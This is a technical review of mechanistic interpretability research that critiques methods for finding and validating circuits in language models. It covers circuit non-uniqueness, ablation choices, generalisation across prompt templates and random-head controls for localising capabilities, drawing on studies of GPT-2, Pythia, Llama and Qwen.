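*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also argues mathematically that low-overlap circuits should be common. It treats each edge as adding a fixed amount to the logits on each prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. The number of possible circuits grows very quickly with the number of edges. If the sums are rounded to a grid and there are more circuits than grid cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell and give nearly the same output. With enough circuits per cell, some of those pairs will also share few edges. The small differences in their logits don't change the model's top answer, provided the model always prefers that answer by a clear margin.

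Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but both could differ from the model. To rule this out, the theorem assumes that a circuit's logits stay close to the full model's. Its formal statement also assumes that two low-overlap sets of edges with matching effects exist, which is much of what it is supposed to show. The additive picture leaves out normalisation and only approximates behaviour near the full model, whereas these circuits omit about 97% of the edges.

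The counting argument is also limited in GPT-2 small. The proof counts one edge per head and MLP, 156 in total, which gives at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. If the output on each prompt is a single number with ten distinguishable values, 46 prompts produce 10⁴⁶ cells, more than there are circuits. The theorem makes it plausible that a task has several circuits but doesn't prove it for this model and these prompts.

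### Found in the model or built from it

Setting everything outside the circuit to zero is a controversial test. Yu and colleagues defend it by arguing that patched activations often keep traces of the original input, which can make an inadequate circuit look good. They report that published circuits drop to near-random performance when the rest of the model is set to zero. But Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, relay a warning that zeros can break a model even when the ablated parts are unimportant.

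A circuit that passes with all other weights set to zero contains enough to do the task, but the intact model may not do the task that way. The search looks for any mask in which the remaining weights give the right answers, so the resulting circuit may perform a computation that never takes place in the intact model.

The three-edge circuit looks like an example. Its only edge into head 10.7 supplies the information the head passes on. No edge supplies the signals that determine where the head attends, so it must attend equally to every token. Head 10.7 is a negative head, meaning it lowers the score of a name it attends to. The subject's name occurs twice and the indirect object's only once, so equal attention would lower the subject's score more and leave the correct name with the higher score.

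If so, the circuit finds the right answer by counting names, using a head that normally works against that answer. This is an inference from how the components are connected. Checking which names the head suppresses when the circuit runs alone could test it.

The number of different circuits also depends on the ablation and the score. The researchers reran ACDC with the heads in different orders. When they ablated edges with values from other prompts, 29% of the edges selected in at least one run appeared in every run. The figure was 4% when they ablated edges with zeros instead.

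They also tried Edge Pruning, which trains a mask but fills in patched activations for the missing edges. When they trained it only to choose the right answer, its two least similar circuits for the indirect-object task overlapped by 6.4%. When they trained it to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34.0%, and accuracy was slightly lower (97.0% instead of 98.7%).

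The researchers attribute the greater agreement to edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. The agreement could equally mean that a choice between two names is too weak a constraint to identify what the model does. Either way, zero ablation can't be the only cause of the disagreement, because overlap is low under Edge Pruning.

### Every circuit in a toy network

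In a small enough network, researchers can test every circuit instead of relying on an optimiser. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and, on average, 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

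Some of the 85 circuits consist of a smaller perfect circuit plus unneeded components, so the count overstates the number of rival mechanisms. Even so, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

They also ran a test without deleting anything. They started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that might carry each algorithm's intermediate values. For each candidate, they patched in activations from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 successful matches in total, so at least in this network, the ambiguity is not a product of zero ablation.

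The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. This is an undercount, because the larger experiments skipped circuits containing 70% or more of the components. In a digit classifier trained to tell 0 from 1, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Networks trained to compute more logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, up to about four gates. A network with more to do may have less room for alternatives. Language models do far more than four things, so the toy counts may be a poor guide to them. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

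### The case for one complete circuit

Hanna and colleagues agree that many circuits can be equally faithful, but they expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be "relatively unique". If a model has several parallel routes to an answer, like the imaginary model with two identical chains, a complete circuit includes all of them. The circuits that seemed to be alternatives are then parts of one larger circuit.

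On this view, the circuit for the indirect-object task might be something like the union of A and B, which has 7% of the model's edges, or the union of the 20 circuits, which has 23%. A circuit of that size is hard to interpret, but it could still correctly describe a computation spread widely through the model. One would have to test the union like any other circuit, because circuits that work separately could interfere with each other when combined.

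A small experiment in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post from a series on choosing between circuits, partly supports Hanna and colleagues. It treats a circuit as one component and the rest of a toy network as its environment, and swaps activations between runs on two inputs. Several circuits tied for the best score on measurements of the circuit's own effect. Measuring the environment's effect singled out one set of nodes, but circuits that connected those nodes with different edges remained tied.

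One toy network with four inputs is weak evidence, but A and B fit the same pattern, sharing far more nodes than edges. A claim about which heads matter may therefore be more likely to be unique than a claim about how they are connected.

The circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* passed only a weak test of completeness, so they do not refute what Hanna and colleagues expected. Nobody has confirmed that expectation for a language model either. Hanna and colleagues could not show that their own circuits were complete, because the 2022 test takes a lot of computation and it is unclear which ablations to try.

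Any circuit that predicts a model's answers or allows control over them is enough for someone who wants only that, but explaining how the model arrives at its answers requires a reason to prefer one circuit to the others. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

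### "The circuit" and "minimal"

One successful search finds a circuit for a given set of prompts, score and ablation. Calling it "the circuit" adds the claim that no substantially different circuit would pass the same tests. Repeating the search from new random starting points gives only weak support for that claim, because runs can produce similar circuits just because the search method favours them. In GPT-2 small, the circuits from two such runs overlapped by 18.5%, while a search that penalised overlap found a pair that overlapped by 4.1%. Failing to find an alternative with a penalised search would be better evidence.

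Proving that a circuit is minimal would not justify calling it "the" circuit either. A network can have several subset-minimal circuits, and more than one may have the smallest possible size. If there is a single smallest circuit, it shows how small a circuit can be and still perform the task under the chosen ablation, which may be unrelated to how the model normally works. Three edges are enough for 86.7% accuracy on the indirect-object task, but they probably use a method that the intact model doesn't.

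## The same task with different prompts

If GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by discarding the name that occurs twice, it should do badly when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which mentions the indirect object again. As a control, they used the same templates but named the subject in the inserted sentence instead.

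| Prompts | Logit difference | Wrong name gets the higher logit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 23.4% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 0.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause of the fall, so the result supports the claim that the model relies on repetition to tell the names apart. But a model that simply discarded every repeated name would have none left to output, and GPT-2 small still ranked the right name higher on 76.6% of these prompts. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second mention of the indirect object, but left the mechanism for later work.

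They ran only the full model on these prompts, so the figures show that the model gets worse, but not whether the 26-head circuit still describes it. A circuit can help to explain the model's mistakes if it makes the same ones, but it is a poor explanation of the model if it still gives the right answer where the model fails.

### A circuit that outperforms the model

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the model and the circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. They also wrote prompts that mention the indirect object three times. The table gives average logit differences.

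| Mentions of the indirect object | Full model | 2022 circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original prompts) | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The 2022 circuit scored 29% higher than the model with two mentions and about 2.6 times as high as the model with three. The model's score with two mentions is well above the 1.23 that Wang and colleagues measured, probably because the two studies used different sentences.

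The circuit does so well because the ablation leaves it able to detect only that the subject repeats, not that the indirect object does too. In the 2022 circuit, the duplicate token and induction heads act only at the subject's second mention, so testing the circuit means ablating the paths to them from the indirect object's second mention. The S-inhibition heads therefore always steer the name movers away from the subject.

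Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the subject's second mention (S2). Head 8.6 is a clear example. In the full model, it divides its attention about equally between the second mentions of the two names, but in the isolated circuit it gives the subject more than twice as much attention as the indirect object.

To find out how the model handles the new prompts, they restored some of the ablated paths and repeated the path patching. With two mentions of the indirect object, ten extra edges brought the circuit to 77% of the model's score. These edges connect the second mention to the three duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads. With three mentions, another ten edges brought it to 79%. The extra edges make the circuit worse at the task but more faithful to the model. Both extended circuits use the same 26 heads and keep all 110 original edges.

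Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The list of heads does generalise, but the published circuit wrongly predicts the model's score on both kinds of new prompt. A claim that these 26 heads matter for choosing between the names still holds when the template changes, but a claim about which tokens they read from does not.

Even the extended circuits score more than a fifth below the model. It is still largely unknown how the model chooses between two repeated names. Head 2.2, a previous token head, may help explain the choice because it favours whichever name came first. Both the model and the extended circuit do better when the indirect object comes first.

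### The worst prompts within a template

A circuit can also fail on prompts from its own template. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which the outputs of the indirect-object, docstring and greater-than circuits differ most from the full model's. For each circuit, they tested a million pairs of normal and corrupted prompts, ablating edges with values from the corrupted prompts. They measured the difference in outputs with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike.

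They ran the test in two ways. The matched version pairs prompts as earlier studies did, so in the indirect-object task both prompts have the same place and object. The mixed version pairs any normal prompt with any corrupted one.

| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: worst | Mixed: mean | Mixed: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
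| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The circuit scores so badly in the worst mixed cases partly because KL divergence is a demanding measure. After "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top prediction is "Tiffany" and the circuit's is "them". Not predicting a name worsens the circuit's score, although its discoverers mainly wanted to explain the choice between two names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixed version by arguing that nothing in the published explanation depends on the place or the object.

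The circuit's errors on the matched cases are harder to excuse. In one case, the prompt says that Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house, then ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob", with a logit 6.5 higher than the next highest. In all ten of the worst matched pairs, the model gives the right name and the circuit repeats the subject.

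Eight of those ten prompts involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, which are three of the eight objects in the word list. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. Ten extreme cases are weak evidence for this, though the circuit also did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace" prompts in the high percentiles of the larger mixed sample. The greater-than circuit has no such failures, since even in its worst cases its most likely answers are years that the task allows.

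Finding rare failures takes more prompts than most circuit studies use. To bound the 99th percentile of the divergence, one can run n independent prompts and use a slightly higher percentile of the sample, such as the 99.5th. The bound fails only if at least 99.5% of the sample lies below the true 99th percentile, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. With 1,049 prompts, the bound holds with 95% probability. Using the sample's 99.95th percentile to bound the true 99.9th percentile with 99.9% probability takes 31,236 prompts.

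The experiments so far include an example of each way in which a model and its circuit can agree or disagree:

| Model | Circuit | Example | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does well | Does well | Greater-than circuit on its worst prompts | The circuit still fits the model |
| Does well | Fails | Stephen, Jacob and the necklace | The model uses something the circuit lacks, or the ablation disrupts the circuit |
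| Gets worse | Gets worse to a similar degree | Extended circuit when both names repeat | The circuit accounts for much of the model's difficulty |
| Gets worse | Does well | 2022 circuit when both names repeat | The ablation removes a difficulty that the model faces |

### One circuit for each prompt

Averages over many prompts can also hide systematic differences in how the model reaches the right answer. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every indirect-object prompt that a model answered correctly. Their method, ACC++, works backwards from the answer and asks why each head attends where it does:

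1. Take a head that affects the right answer's logit and one pair of tokens, d and s, where the head attends from d to s. Before normalisation, the attention score is x_dᵀΩx_s, where x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the two tokens and Ω combines the head's query and key weights.
2. Split x_d into the outputs of all earlier components, and split each output along the directions to which Ω responds (its singular vectors). Each combination of component and direction is a candidate signal. Do the same for x_s.
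3. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention, and remove the largest ones until the attention falls below a threshold.
4. Add the removed signals to the circuit as edges, and repeat the procedure for the heads that sent them.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for prompts that name the indirect object first and one for prompts that name the subject first. The rest of the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by wording instead. The prompt differences that matter in one model therefore may not matter in another.

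Name mover head 9.9 belongs to the circuits in both GPT-2 clusters but receives very different signals in each. When the subject comes first, four heads mark the indirect object with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to the marked name. When the indirect object comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure, because the indirect object is not the second item. Localising the mechanism to head 9.9 would be correct for both word orders but would not show this difference.

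A language model wrote the labels, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed a test of whether their labels fit strongly activating text better than random text. The method also depends on a heuristic threshold and does not trace what caused an MLP to send a signal.

A similar pattern appears in mGPT, a multilingual model, on prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits clustered by name order and then by language. They shared many components, but the signals were partly different.

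Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits from one cluster work on prompts from the other, so it is unclear how much the structural differences affect the model's answers.

### 75 circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies such transfer tests to circuits for a copying task, varying only how common the words are. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model has to output the target. The rule is the same for every word, so a model has no obvious need for separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

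The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in The Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised, so each band contained 703 lower-case words with the same mix of lengths. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

For each of the five conditions, they generated three independent datasets of 1,500 prompts. They searched for a circuit on each dataset in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using ACDC, which removes edges one at a time. This gave 75 circuits, which they tested on held-out prompts. They set ACDC's threshold for each model on the control condition alone, then used it for every band. The four larger models answered at least 92.9% of prompts correctly in every band. The smallest answered 30% to 67% correctly, so its results are harder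 to interpret.

Word frequency clearly affected the circuits. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, for example, they kept 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands.

But the difference in overlap was small. In the largest model, the Jaccard index averaged 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so most of the disagreement came from repeating the search on new prompts. A researcher with only one circuit per band would see that the circuits shared little more than a third of the edges, and might conclude that the model processes rare and common words differently.

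### Do the different circuits do different work?

Circuits from one band usually worked on the others. In the largest model, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the other bands, and the difference was similarly small in the other models. But circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger.

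They also tested the edges that differ between circuits. They started with a strict core of edges found in all five conditions, added edges from one band's circuit, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band:

Transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the circuit's own band

A value of 1 means the added edges help every band equally, and a value near 0 means they help only the circuit's own band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the circuit's own band and 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 0.97. The smallest model had the lowest efficiency, 0.81.

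According to the paper, the added edges are those that occur in only one condition. But the added set probably included every edge outside the strict core, because in all five models the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. If so, the test shows that whole circuits transfer well, without isolating the edges unique to one band.

By itself, the strict core keeps 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. A looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. This is consistent with many edges being interchangeable. If the search selects different ones each time, few will appear in all five conditions, even though the circuits perform the same function.

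In another experiment, the researchers copied the residual stream at the final token from one prompt into another, both within and across bands. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time in both cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the results come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. Copying it would then change the output however the model had computed the answer.

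### Would the tests detect a real difference?

A failure to find specialised circuits is weak evidence that none exist if the tests can't detect them. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and give an answer from a memorised table after the other. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the last three of four layers impaired copying but spared the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

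The method found the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly between datasets. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.211 and reached 57.7% two-choice accuracy on each other's prompts. Their transfer efficiency was about zero (−0.056).

This shows that the tests can detect a large difference, such as one between attention heads and MLPs. The researchers acknowledge that it does not show the tests would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model. On the copying task, they estimate that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, on a circuit's own band, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

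They did find an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which they attribute to the choice of ablation because it was not statistically significant when they used zeros or means. This argument is weak for the three largest models. Zero ablation left these models' circuits near chance, so there was hardly any accuracy to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but the results varied too much for it to be significant. The evidence supports the conclusion that frequency produces no reliable large difference in mechanism, but it doesn't establish that the computation is identical.

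A second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, also transferred well between bands, with efficiencies of 94% to 99%. After correction for multiple tests, only the 410-million-parameter model's circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 points. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four of the five models.

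The circuits for both tasks came from one family of models, nearly all of them were found with one search method, and each condition had three datasets. The circuits don't distinguish token positions or the features within a component, so these tests would miss the kind of difference that Nainani and colleagues found, where the extra edges connect the same heads to the input at another token.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

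For their main results, the researchers used edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the search selected. They report that most circuit studies use the more permissive source-level evaluation, which keeps every edge leaving a component if the search selected any of them. Suppose a search selects three of the 100 edges leaving a head. Edge-level evaluation replaces the head's signal on the other 97 with corrupted values, while source-level evaluation leaves all 100 intact.

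Evaluating the strict core at source level instead of edge level can greatly change its measured accuracy. In the largest model, its accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. The largest model's full circuits already reached 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points to their score.

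Source-level evaluation can also hide differences between circuits. Two circuits that select different edges from the same components become identical when the evaluation restores all the other edges from those components.

The right level of evaluation depends on the claim. A paper that only localises a behaviour to three heads makes no claim about where their outputs go, so it can reasonably keep all the edges that leave those heads. Edge-level evaluation is needed when a paper claims to have found the connections between components.

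### Which prompts to hold out

The indirect-object results show that a circuit found on one template can misdescribe how the model handles another. The copying results show the opposite danger, that circuits that look very different may perform the same function. Held-out prompts can help distinguish these cases if they vary the right features.

Fresh prompts from the same template mainly test whether a result depends on particular names or objects. They keep everything the template fixes, such as the number of names and which one repeats. S2 hacking went unnoticed on the original prompts because the subject was the only repeated name, so adding more prompts of that kind would not have revealed it.

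A new template is most useful when two explanations predict different results on it. For example, the three-edge circuit in GPT-2 small seems to choose the right name by counting. If it does, it should fall to chance when both names occur twice and choose the subject when the indirect object occurs three times. The full model still favours the indirect object on average in both cases, so these prompts could show that the model doesn't rely on counting alone.

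Other templates should change something that the explanation treats as irrelevant, such as the object or the wording. If the model still does well and the circuit fails, either the explanation is incomplete or the ablation is causing the failure. Repeating the test with a different ablation can help tell which.

To test whether a model uses different mechanisms for two templates, a researcher can search for circuits on several samples from each template, then run every circuit on held-out prompts from both, using edge-level evaluation. If the circuits transfer well between samples of the same template but badly between templates, while the full model does well on both, the model probably relies on different connections for the two templates. If the circuits transfer as well between templates as within them, differences in their edges are not evidence of different mechanisms.

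The number of templates tested limits how far such a result generalises. If a circuit matches the model on all 1,000 random prompts from one template, one can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.3% of that template's prompts. If it passes on all of five held-out templates, one can only be 95% confident that it fails on less than 45% of templates, no matter how many names the researcher tries in each. This bound also assumes that the five are a random sample of the ways to pose the task, which is rarely true of templates written by one research team.

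## A few heads and one capability: testing specificity

A broad capability such as mathematics has no single template, so researchers usually measure it with a benchmark of varied questions. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, report that a model's score on such a benchmark can depend heavily on five attention heads. When they set five heads to zero in the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 82.6% to 22.1%, while its average on four general benchmarks fell by one percentage point.

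They call these heads task-specific, a term that can cover several claims. Each claim needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| These heads matter more than others would | Ablate equally many random heads in the same layers |
| Other tasks don't need these heads | Ablate the same heads and measure other tasks |
| These heads do little else | Measure what the heads contribute on ordinary text |

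### Finding five heads with 100 evaluations

Llama 3.1 8B, one of the six models in the study, has 1,024 heads. Ablating each one separately takes 1,024 evaluations. A greedy search, which removes the most damaging head and then retests all the others, takes about 5,120 evaluations to find five heads. Bair and colleagues needed as few as 100 because they ablated many heads at once:

1. Draw random subsets of heads. For the maths search in Llama 3.1 8B, they drew 100 subsets of about 20 heads, balanced so that each head appeared about twice.
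2. Set the heads in one subset to zero, measure the model's accuracy on 100 questions, and repeat for every subset.
3. Fit the equation y = β₀ + Φx + ε. Here y lists the measured accuracies, β₀ is the estimated accuracy with nothing ablated, and Φ is a table with a 1 wherever a subset includes a head and a 0 elsewhere. The unknown x lists the effect of ablating each head, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.
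4. Take the five heads with the most negative effects, ablate them together, and measure accuracy on the full benchmark.

The third step has 100 equations and 1,024 unknowns, so infinitely many values of x fit the data. Bair and colleagues choose among them with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large effects:

x̂ = argmin (1/2M) ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ‖x‖₁

M is the number of subsets, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute effects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes most effects to exactly zero. This penalty is standard in compressed sensing, the reconstruction of a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. If only k of N heads matter and their effects are additive, the number of measurements needed grows roughly as k log(N/k), much more slowly than N.

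### What the sparsity assumption builds in

Suppose a model has eight heads, numbered 0 to 7. The first run ablates heads 4, 5, 6 and 7, the second ablates 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third ablates 1, 3, 5 and 7. Accuracy falls by 40 points in the first and third runs and doesn't change in the second. An effect of 40 points from head 5 would explain these results, but so would effects of 40 points each from heads 1 and 4. The Lasso selects head 5 because it penalises the total size of the effects, which is 40 points for head 5 and 80 for heads 1 and 4. If heads 1 and 4 were responsible, the Lasso would have selected a head that does nothing.

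Ablating head 5 alone would expose the mistake. The method's fourth step makes this kind of check, so the large drops that Bair and colleagues report are real effects of the heads they chose. But their list would be short however widely the capability is spread, because the penalty favours explanations with few heads and the researchers take only the top five.

Bair and colleagues also tried WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The method again returned five heads for each subject in Llama 3.1 8B, but ablating them lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 3.2 points, so the sparsity assumption can fail. They suggest that localisation is a general principle of how transformers are organised, which seems too strong a conclusion from five capabilities, one of which did not fit.

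The method also assumes that the effects of ablating several heads roughly add up, so it can rarely detect heads that can replace each other. If each run ablates 2% of the heads, a given pair is ablated together in about 0.04% of runs, so 100 runs will probably not include it. This may be why greedy search, which retests the remaining heads after each removal, did much better on rhyming in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating the five heads it found lowered performance by 59.3 points, compared with 34.5 for the sparse method. On swearing, ablating four heads lowered performance by 95.3 points, but also ablating the fifth reduced the drop to 85.4.

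The choice of heads is also uncertain. With 100 subsets, the method found on average only a third of the five maths heads ranked highest by one-at-a-time ablation, and with 300 it found just over half. In Llama 3.1 8B, two versions of the sparse method and two greedy searches agreed on two maths heads, 15.13 and 16.21, and on only one head each for coding, swearing and rhyming. Ablating just the two maths heads lowered the maths score by about 35 points, which is most of the average drop from ablating five. The evidence is much stronger for those two heads than for the other three.

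### The size of the drops

The table shows the average change in percentage points after ablating five heads. The maths benchmark is GSM8K, and the coding benchmark is MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The swearing score is the number of swear words in the ablated model's answers relative to the intact model's. The last column shows the largest average drop on the general benchmarks for any of the four sets of heads.

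| Model | Heads in model | Maths | Coding | Swearing | Rhyming | General, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | −40.6 | −11.7 | −80.0 | −18.3 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | −40.8 | −10.4 | −36.0 | −20.1 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | −22.8 | −6.9 | −73.0 | −32.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1,920 | −23.3 | −36.0 | −32.6 | −30.1 | −2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | −60.5 | −34.9 | −61.2 | −27.7 | −3.7 |
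| Qwen 2.5 3B | 512 | −31.7 | −49.0 | −21.8 | −17.4 | −1.8 |

The maths result doesn't depend much on using zero ablation. In Llama 3.1 8B, mean ablation of the top five heads lowered the score by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 for zero ablation. The swearing results are much less secure because that test has only 12 prompts, the search used six of them, and the drops had a standard deviation of up to 30 points between runs.

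Bair and colleagues' figures don't support their further claim that larger models localise capabilities more strongly. A model that starts with a higher maths score can lose more points, so the loss is better measured as a share of the original score. By that measure, the loss shrank with size in the Llama models, from 69% in the smallest to 62% in the middle one and 52% in the largest. The Qwen models show no consistent trend, with losses of 50%, 73% and 51% from smallest to largest.

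The study claims only that the heads are necessary. In preliminary experiments, models that kept the task-specific heads but lost most of the other heads did poorly, so the study doesn't describe the task-specific heads as a self-contained circuit.

### More damage than random heads

Removing any five heads might damage a model, so a large drop means little without a comparison. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating five random heads lowered the score on GSM8K by 6.0 points on average and on MBPP by 1.2 points, far less than ablating the chosen heads did. Bair and colleagues ran this control in only one model, and they don't say whether the random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones.

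A control that uses heads from other layers can make the chosen heads look more or less special than they are, because some layers contain heads that the whole model depends on. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, ablating a single head in the second layer, head 1.29, lowered maths accuracy from 78.5% to 1.2%.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) mainly tests induction on random tokens, where the model should predict B after the sequence A, B, filler, A. Xu selects the heads that attend to B at least 50 times as strongly as uniform attention would and sets them to zero. As a control, Xu removes the same number of random heads from each of the same layers. The table shows how often the model ranked the right token first.

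| Model | Heads ablated | Intact model | Without the chosen heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

In Pythia, the chosen heads clearly matter more than their neighbours. The same seems true in OLMo, although its accuracy of 1.00% is only 20 of the 2,000 test sequences. In OLMoE, removing the random heads lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and removing the chosen heads lowered it by 4.8, so without a control, removing almost any four heads in those layers might have looked impressive. Xu suggests that these layers contain many other heads that contribute to induction.

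But each figure in the last column comes from a single random draw. When Xu repeated a similar control for a larger set of heads in Pythia 1B, accuracy after random ablation ranged from 0.65% to 28.30% over eight draws, and the original draw had given 36.05%. So removing random heads can make the model several times better at the task, for reasons Xu could not identify. Xu recommends at least five draws when the control has a large or unexpected effect. Using several draws every time would be safer, because you can't tell from one draw whether its result is typical.

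More than one set of heads can pass this test. In the same three models, ablating eight or nine heads that attend to the previous token also reduced induction accuracy to between 0% and 0.30%. Xu explains that these heads supply information that the induction heads use. The control results for this experiment are identical to those in the table above, although the previous-token sets are larger and the controls should have used different heads. Xu may have reused the earlier controls, in which case they were not matched.

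Comparing the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers also doesn't test whether heads in other layers matter as much. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on children's stories that included a test of recalling a code word. In one of these models, the method chose four heads in the last two layers. Removing them lowered recall from 52.6% to 27.3%, while removing random heads from those layers left it at 51.8%. But removing four first-layer heads that the method had chosen in a different training run lowered recall to 25.1%.

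### Eight random sets that do as well

Random controls can also test sufficiency. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in accelerator collisions, by whether they come from top quarks or from lighter quarks or gluons. They kept the six of its 16 heads that did the most damage when ablated one at a time, and set the other ten to zero.

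Rai and Ganguly scored the result by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind, which is 0.5 by chance. The full model reached 0.979 and the six heads 0.953, which they report as 97.3% of the full performance. The six heads retain 94% of the full model's improvement over chance.

Rai and Ganguly also tested 200 random sets of six heads. These averaged 0.869, and eight did at least as well as the chosen set. If the sample is representative, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets would match or beat it. They accept that their circuit is not uniquely good and state that they did not run a true minimality test.

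Head 0.1 alone reaches 0.868, about the same as an average random set of six heads, so much of the circuit's advantage may come from that head. Only about three in eight random sets contain it, so comparing the circuit with random sets that all include head 0.1 would be a better test of the other five heads.

The jet model also shows how badly the additivity assumption can fail. Ablating head 0.1 lowered the logit difference by about 1.5, but ablating heads 0.1 and 0.2 together lowered it by only 0.7.

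Some random controls are easier to beat than others, depending on what they contain. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts a GPT-2 small circuit as specific if it is more faithful than a random subgraph with the same number of edges. On all seven tasks held out from training, the random subgraphs had a faithfulness of 0.00. But a random subgraph of a few hundred edges, drawn from about 32,000, probably includes few complete routes from input to output, so almost any connected circuit would beat it. Random heads that keep all their connections, as in the jet study, are harder to beat.

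### Which other tasks?

Removing head 1.29 from Llama 3.1 8B lowers its maths score by 77 points, far more than removing random heads does. But the head is not specific to maths, because removing it also lowers the model's score by 49 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and by 45 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal. Removing them often makes the model repeat itself or produce nonsense.

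The sparse method sometimes returns universal heads, which the researchers filter out before reporting task-specific results. They emphasise that the search does not select for heads that affect only one task. This is true of the regression, but the filter removes the heads that would most clearly contradict the claim of specificity.

Even so, removing the maths heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered general benchmark scores by only 1.0 point on average, and the figures for five random heads average 1.1. The maths heads therefore matter no more to those benchmarks than random heads do.

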